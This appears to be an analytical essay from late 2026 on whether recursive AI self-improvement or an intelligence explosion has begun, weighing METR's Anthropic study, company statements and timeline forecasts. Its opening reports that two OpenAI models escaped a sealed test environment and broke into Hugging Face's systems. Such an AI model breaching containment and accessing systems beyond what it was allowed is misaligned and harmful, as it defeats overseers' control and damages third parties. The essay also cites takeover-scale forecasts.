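Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on July 25, 2026. According to ABC News, he added that this was the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table". In the reported remarks, he named no process or starting event, so it's unclear what had changed since the takeoff of 2025. Days before the episode came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The break-in is evidence about how well OpenAI controls its models, but it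 doesn't directly show whether AI is getting better at building AI.

Musk's statements differ from one another. In February 2025, as Klainerman quotes him, he placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity". In January 2026 he saw its "very early stages" in Moltbook, which suggests a takeoff through AI systems interacting. By July he was pointing to ability instead. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes him as saying, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." AI is superhuman at many things, as pocket calculators have been at arithmetic for half a century, but superintelligence requires outperforming humans at practically every intellectual task.

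Hassabis made a weaker claim. Foothills come before the mountain, so someone who denies that the singularity has begun could agree with him. Yet Axios cited the phrase to support its conclusion that the architects of AI increasingly believe the event horizon is behind them. Axios also reported that Hassabis was moving from running Google DeepMind day to day to a job focused on the future of artificial general intelligence, which also suggests that he expects the singularity itself to come later.

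The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and states "We are not there yet". Anthropic thinks the most likely future for now is one in which AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results. It says a flattening of the curves that measure AI's abilities would count against its expectations, and reports that none has flattened so far.

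All of these speakers gain if people believe them. Altman runs OpenAI, Hassabis works for Google, Musk owns a competitor of both, and Anthropic's figures describe the product it sells. Axios reports that investors have already put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up pursuing self-improving AI. These incentives are a reason to look for measurements that somebody else has checked, though they don't make the statements false.

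### Must an AI change its own weights?

Six days after Altman's podcast, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They took the singularity to require machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and argued that current AI does neither.

Riemer and Peter's main argument is that a model doesn't change its own weights as it runs. Weights are the billions of numbers inside a neural network that determine what it does. Developers set them during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. The model that broke into Hugging Face had the same weights after the break-in, so it had learned nothing from it. A smarter model requires another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter grant that AI helps with this work, for example by generating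 training data and writing code, but people start every round of improvement.

Ord thinks of the loop differently, counting AI's help with AI research as feedback. A model with frozen weights can write the code that trains its successor, so the loop can run even if no model changes after it is trained.

This difference explains why the two sides can look at the same laboratory, agree on the facts about weights, and still disagree about whether AI improves itself. Requiring an AI to change its own weights is also a poor test for an explosion, because an AI that could do so might gain very little from it. AlphaZero changed its own weights through self-play in 2017 and became better only at board games.

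Who starts each round is a question of fact, and the company and its critics mostly agree on the answer. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. It quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wrote in October 2025 that the industry had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", but not self-improving AI. Klainerman makes a stricter version of the same objection by requiring improvement without continuing human intervention.

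Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that AI could surpass human intelligence, because human and machine abilities don't fall on a single scale. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at some things any child can do. This is a fair criticism of talk about AI "catching up", but a weaker objection to the usual definition of superintelligence, since observers can compare machines with the best people one task at a time.

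So the dispute over weights explains much of the disagreement between Riemer and Peter and someone like Ord. Data are needed to settle how much AI is speeding up research and whether that will lead to further speed-ups, because the dispute over weights explains none of the disagreement on those questions.

### What more code shows

Companies most often quote figures about code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Reviewing the code has also become a bottleneck.

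The code seems to work more often than it used to. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree.

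Some of the extra code is work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Such fixes are valuable, but they don't necessarily speed up the development of the next model.

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated what Anthropic's eightfold figure implies for research output. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, producing eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes.

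Research also needs computers, so its pace rises by less than researchers' output. Kwa used an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55, so 2.8 times the output gives 1.8 times the pace. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In an early trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for the longer code lowers the results of the same formulas.

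| | Counting every line | If AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8× | 4.4× |
| Output per researcher | 2.8× | 2.1× |
| Pace of research | 1.8× | 1.5× |

Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, which nobody would have written by hand. His own best guess for the increase in output per researcher was a factor of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The calculation is most useful for showing how an eightfold rise in code can translate into less than a doubling in the pace of research.

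Staff estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Such estimates can be unreliable. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey partly for this reason, and also for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

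People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of what they produced rather than their speed. If AI cuts the time needed to build a dashboard from two days to an hour, the gain in speed is huge, but the gain in value is much smaller if the dashboard was never worth two days of work.

### Research that AI does itself

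Some experiments have AI do the research itself. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up, as much as it can, a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so the 52-fold figure is not an estimate of how much faster real training has become.

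In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision each method closed. Two people closed 23% of it in about a week, or roughly 80 hours of combined work. The agents closed 97%, but they worked about ten times as long, for a total of 800 hours. Their computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

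Both experiments are good evidence that AI can already do research on AI when someone has defined the goal and can measure progress towards it, but they don't show whether the models would have picked a goal worth pursuing.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The test shows that models are improving, but not whether a laboratory would do better by following their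 suggestions throughout.

Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals. It thinks people are better, for now, at picking important problems, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an approach. It also suggests that AI may in time acquire this kind of judgement, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny.

These results are consistent with each other if AI is good at improving a given metric but much worse at choosing which metric to improve. Anthropic argues that research would keep getting faster even if that never changed, because most progress comes from small improvements and each researcher could direct far more work. In that case, people would still be part of the loop.

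### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

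METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

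METR was confident that the extra speed did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

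Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) soon repeated the finding without its qualifications, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's statement was about well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling caused by AI. In the public version of its August risk report, it put the effect at "not yet" a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one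 of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's figures also allow a rough check on the crossover, the point at which AI contributes more than people do. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the laboratory would still move at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI then accounts for 0.8 of every 2 units of progress, or 40%. If AI were responsible for the same 80% of the increase but the pace were 1.3 times the old one, its share would be 18%. At 3 times the old pace, it would be 53%. Any help that AI was already giving before October 2025 would raise all three shares. The crossover could therefore have happened at Anthropic,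 though the central estimate of 40% is below the 50% threshold.

### Whether progress is still speeding up

If AI doubled the pace of research in 2026 but didn't speed it up any further, progress would continue at the doubled pace, without an explosion. Comparing one period with another, as METR did, can't distinguish this one-time speedup from a pace that is still rising.

Anthropic argues in its essay that progress is accelerating, on the grounds that the length of software tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before. But growth slowed across the essay's own three examples of Claude models. In March 2024, the best Claude model could complete tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later the figure was about an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours, so task length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold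 in the second. Three models are too few to overturn a trend based on many, but they show how much the measured growth rate depends on which models are compared.

The measure is also nearing its upper limit. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of METR's tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If the tests can no longer distinguish between the best models, a laboratory could speed up a great deal without the scores showing it.

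In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam makes the fullest recent case that no intelligence explosion is under way. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but asks whether the process would run away even if it became fully autonomous. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's reasons:

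- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each further improvement in AI buys a smaller increase in the pace of research.
- Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of acceleration yet.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further advance requires more research spending than the last. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and computing a laboratory uses on a problem, the more of the work is wasted or repeats what others have done.

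METR's study, published six weeks after Naam's essay, is the best reply to his last point. Naam could see only public models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models' scores could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, but argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, though Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding.

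In the passage Smith quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers the point about short pieces of research. He argues that AI goes from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever it can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Mathematics went this way, and AI research also produces results that a computer can check. The experiments at Anthropic support his argument for work that improves a given measure. AI may be slower to improve at choosing projects, because nobody can quickly check whether a proposal was worth a year's work.

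Neither reply resolves the problem of diminishing returns. A feedback loop that is too weak to keep itself going can still make research much faster. If the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself, each gain leads to another half as large, and the total, including the first gain, adds up to twice the first. A laboratory with this loop would eventually progress twice as fast as it would without feedback, but only as long as people kept supplying new researchers and computers.

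The same sum shows how widely estimates of the loop's strength differ. Naam estimates that the loop has 10% to 20% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which would raise the pace of progress by only 11% to 25%. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 60%, which would make progress 2.5 times as fast once the effects had fully built up. METR's central figures imply that AI has raised the pace by about 67%, which would correspond to a strength of 40%. The comparison is crude because the three measured different things and the effects at Anthropic may still be building up. But it suggests that Naam's estimate is too low, and that the loop could be much stronger than he thinks without sustaining itself.

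Laboratories also keep adding computers, so it is hard to tell whether progress would accelerate without the additions. Kwa estimates that computing grows threefold a year. By his figures, that would make total research input grow about 1.6-fold a year even if AI's contribution stopped increasing. Ord wants laboratories to report successive generation times, which would also show whether the loop itself was getting shorter.

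### Which starting events have happened

Two of the six starting events do not depend on what happens inside laboratories. One is the arrival of superintelligence. An essay on Noahpinion calls it "certainly here" because AI's remaining weaknesses disappear almost as fast as people can find them. But in Anthropic's account of mid-2026, AI was still weak at choosing research goals, which matters more than most weaknesses in a machine that is supposed to design its successor. The companies' unreleased models might do better, but nobody outside the companies can test them.

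The same essay observes that, despite this, "the world remains much the same", which counts against a jump in economic growth. World output would have to grow several times faster than it does now to double in four years.

Altman was right in 2025 that a takeoff had started if any help from AI with AI research counts, but on that definition it had started long before. His claim of July 2026 can't be judged until he says what he meant. If Musk meant superintelligence in July, he was wrong. Hassabis and Anthropic put the decisive event in the future, and the public data don't contradict them.

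| Starting event | Verdict, December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research at all | Met | All of METR's estimates for Anthropic are above 1, and Naam agrees that AI helps to improve AI |
| Crossover | Not measurable from public data | AI's share of progress at Anthropic could be anywhere from about 18% to 53%, and the key evidence is confidential |
| Full automation | Not met | People still choose the research goals and judge the results |
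| Acceleration without people | Not met | People still take part; whether progress would accelerate with constant staff and computing is not measurable from public data |
| First superintelligence | Not met | By Anthropic's account, people are still better than AI at choosing research goals |
| Jump in economic growth | Not met | World output is growing far more slowly than a four-year doubling requires |

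## Reading a forecast of when it will begin

By December 2026, four of the six starting events had clearly not happened, so anyone who gives a date for them is making a forecast. To judge it, or to compare it with another, a reader needs to find four things:

- *The event.* This could be an AI that takes over AI research, one that beats every human expert, or a change in the economy.
- *The probability.* A date means little until the forecaster gives the chance of the event happening by then.
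- *The people and the date.* It matters who answered, how someone chose them, and what they could have known at the time.
- *The condition.* Many forecasts assume that the event happens at all, or that nobody slows AI down on purpose.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists the events people have in mind when they discuss AI "timelines". These include an AI system with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, the point of no return, AI taking over AI research, AI visibly taking charge, and everyone dying.

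A year given without a probability is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. But it can also be the most likely year, which may be much earlier. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. Seven months later they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 5%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the probabilities don't add up to 50% until the end of that year.

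### The dates that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil gave

Good thought in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous online catalogue. The event was well defined, and it didn't happen. But if Good meant a probability of 60%, forecasts like his should be wrong four times in ten, so this miss is only weak evidence about his judgement. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, hedged less when he wrote in the same year that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do".

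The catalogue sorts predictions into falsified and open, with no category for those that came true. So it can show that distinguished people have given wrong dates for AI, but not how often.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the first date, and the second is still four years away. The forecast would be fairly easy to check if a machine surpassed people by itself. But Vinge also allowed for a person and a computer together counting as one superhuman mind. He gave no test for that, so someone could argue that a mathematician working with a 2026 AI model already qualifies.

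Kurzweil predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. Whether he is judged right may depend on which test people use, because current AI is far ahead of most people in mathematics but behind them in choosing research goals.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities | By 2000 | Failed |
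| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open for machines alone, too loose to score for people combined with computers |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computers match human intelligence | 2029 | Open, but needs an agreed test |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Technology transforms human life irreversibly | 2045 | Open, but "irreversibly" is too loose to score |

### Similar events, very different medians

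Forecasters can give very different dates for events that sound almost the same. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

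An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Most of that gap must come from how people respond to the question. Anyone who compares a median for "all tasks" from one survey with a median for "all jobs" from another could mistake the gap for a disagreement about AI.

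Both questions also asked only what would be feasible. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points of the distribution instead of one median year. For these researchers, the summary would be a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations is feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Readers can then see that the researchers were very unsure.

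Charts that track several forecasters on one axis can hide differences in what they are forecasting. For one such chart, the forecasting company FutureSearch defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to automate most purely cognitive work, doing it better, faster and more cheaply than people. The company admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters shown.

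### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's latest results on AGI, from a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

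Under the survey's definition, AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work. It must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. An AI that a company kept for its own research would not count, so the panel's date could come years after a system this capable first ran in a laboratory.

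The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. By the same calculation, it is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians from two different questions.

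The panel was also predicting its own future opinion. This makes little difference when the question is whether a majority will say yes, unless the panelists are slow to recognise AGI. It mattered more in an earlier survey, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented those percentages as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress may be almost certain that rapid progress won't happen. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced it.

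AGI in this sense need not be a break in history. Another question in the 2026 survey was closer to the idea of such a break. Respondents estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave level 10 a probability of 11% and level 9 a probability of 24%. The superforecasters gave level 10 a probability of 8.5%.

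### The forecasts of November 2026

METR published its study of Anthropic on November 5, and several forecasters revised their predicted dates within weeks. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, Dwarkesh Patel had suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

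He gave no probability for either event. His headline calls the second one superintelligence, but AI that only matches the best experts would not meet the usual definition.

His main new reason was that, in three years, models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving famous open problems in mathematics. He concedes that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better. This argument supports his date for AI researchers better than his date for every field, because results in fields such as history or management are harder to test.

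Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, much sooner than the title of an earlier episode with him, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, suggested.

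Erdil's words in the interview differ slightly from the summary. He gave a probability of "10-20%" over the next three years, which runs to November 2029 rather than the end of 2028. He described a feedback loop that, on a fixed stock of computers, might fit ten years of progress into six months. A forecast's event, deadline and probability can change between the conversation and the headline, so the original is worth finding.

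*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, gives forecasts for two milestones. A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than go without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. All the group's members expect the first milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

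Paul Christiano's estimate is also conditional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. If governments or companies adopted the pause Christiano was calling for and no such superintelligence arrived by November 2027, his forecast would not have failed.

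| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Likely, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Patel | AI as good as the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years | None given |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
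| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | By November 2027 | One in three, without a slowdown |
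| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |
| Expert panel | AGI by the institute's definition | By 2050 | About 40%, or 50% if it happens before 2100 |

### How much disagreement is left

The forecasters who gave dates for AI that can take over AI research gave similar estimates. Lifland and colleagues put the probability that it arrives in 2027 above 50%, and Mowshowitz puts it below 50%, "but not so far under". These forecasters do not represent the full range of opinion, because they all follow the same debate and were reacting to the same study.

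Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree more about what follows. They answered the same question with the same deadline in the same month, so their difference can't come from definitions. At 20%, the odds against the event are four to one, and at 50% they are even. Erdil doubts that the software loop could run through many orders of magnitude before stalling if the stock of computers and data were fixed. So he and Kokotajlo disagree about how strong the loop is, which nobody has measured well. Both think even the lower figure is high enough to require a plan.

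The gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel widens from 23 years to about 30 when their forecasts are compared for similar events. The 23-year gap is between 2027, the project's date for an AI researcher, and 2050, the panel's date if AGI arrives this century. For AI that is better than experts at nearly everything, Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds by the end of 2027. The panel's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2057, although its standard is the 90th percentile and Lifland and colleagues use the top expert.

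Erdil was the sceptic in his debate, yet he gives full automation a 50% chance by 2040, while the panel gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's requirements about price and commercial availability might account for a few years of the difference. The choice of experts probably matters too. In a 2025 round of the survey, the 277 experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people who worked in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The panel also answered about six months before Erdil did.

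### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Surveys give dates but seldom much of the reasoning behind them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August or September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

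The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grow exponentially and, past a certain point, the process continues without human intervention. This definition treats the feedback loop, its acceleration and its independence from people as a single event. The printed list of questions replaces exponential growth with "explosive growth" beyond human comprehension, so a researcher could accept one version and reject the other.

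The definition of automated AI research was much looser, covering any AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. Field and colleagues chose this definition to avoid steering the participants, but a good coding assistant might already have met it.

Seventeen participants expected a similar path, in which AI first makes researchers faster, though people still have to check its work. It then handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction. Finally, it runs complete research cycles, and companies try to remove people from the process because people have become the slowest part. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both.

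The participants disagreed about how clear this path is. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome, although one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. All the company researchers said that colleagues regularly discussed self-improvement, while one PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

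Either company researchers or academics could have the more accurate view. Company researchers see unreleased models and have seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong, but they work for firms that need investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Academics have fewer reasons to exaggerate, but their profession rewards criticism and they see new systems later.

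Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but we can't assume that 80% of all AI researchers agree, because people who had thought about the subject were much more likely to take part. Seven participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight from related conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Even a random sample of 25 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. One author devised the categories alone, and the AI model Claude sorted participants into the groups shown in the charts, such as those who saw a clear path and those who saw obstacles.

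The interviews are most useful for the reasons and milestones they give, some of which can now be checked. One company researcher expected the length of software tasks that AI can complete to double every four months, and thought 40 hours was perhaps five doublings away. On that schedule, AI would reach about five hours by May 2026 and 40 hours by May 2027. METR's figure for Mythos Preview in May 2026 was already at least 16 hours.

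### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In the same months of 2025, the institute's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026, about a year after the experts answered. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a feat of this kind was around 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

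Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this one case doesn't prove that the experts judged badly, but the other misses make bad luck a less convincing explanation. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September. In spring 2026, the panel expected AI to complete tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

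Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

Even forecasts that specialists update often can go out of date. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. Even the most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The three forecasters now think METR's study implies that it is, so the August forecast no longer reflects their views.

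However, an old forecast for the automation of AI research needs more correction than one for superintelligence, and the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect a jump in economic growth any sooner. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's study is evidence only about the automation of AI research, so it shouldn't change the view of someone who thought that AI would get stuck later for lack of data from other fields.
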